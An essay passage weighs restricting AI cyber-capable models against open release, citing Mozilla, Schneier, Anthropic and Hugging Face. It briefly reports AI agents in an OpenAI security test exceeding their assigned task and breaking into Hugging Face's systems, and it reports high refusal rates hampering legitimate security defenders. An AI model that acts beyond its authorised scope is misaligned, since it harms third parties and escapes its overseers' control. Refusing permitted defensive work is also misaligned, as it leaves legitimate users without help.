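Supporters of restriction argue that even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for them to prepare. Clymer and colleagues cite a related argument from Jamie Bernardi and others, who work on societal adaptation, that a society can become safer by getting better at withstanding misuse as well as by preventing it. Mozilla's 271 fixes fit this argument, since they protect everyone who updates Firefox.

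Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but he didn't provide a comparison of his own. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing the details. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview did find more flaws than Opus 4.6, although Mozilla used the two models on different versions of Firefox and may have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

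Other evidence supports Schneier's view. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard after half a year. Anthropic says this is because companies were fixing their own software and didn't have to go through volunteers. If so, the people available to make repairs mattered more than which model found the flaws. VulnCheck also noted that another security company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

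Both sides may be right about different skills. Many models can find flaws, and GLM‑5.3 does so about as well as Fable 5. Models have differed more in turning a flaw into a working attack. Restricting that skill hinders attackers more than it hinders people who only want to repair their code, because fixing a flaw usually doesn't require building a complete attack. But penetration testers need the skill, as does anyone who has to prove to a skeptical manager that a flaw is dangerous.

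Restriction makes these defenders' work harder. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security tasks. Attackers can meanwhile switch to a less guarded model, so restriction could slow defenders more than attackers once a good open model is available.

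Supporters of open models can point to a 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI security test went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM‑5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

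The two sides disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can use a new model during an attack, so it benefits immediately from open access. A hospital that takes months to install an update benefits more from delay, as long as someone is fixing its software in the meantime. In November, 4,458 reported open-source flaws still had no known patch, so paying more people to check reports and write patches would probably help that hospital more than another month of restriction.
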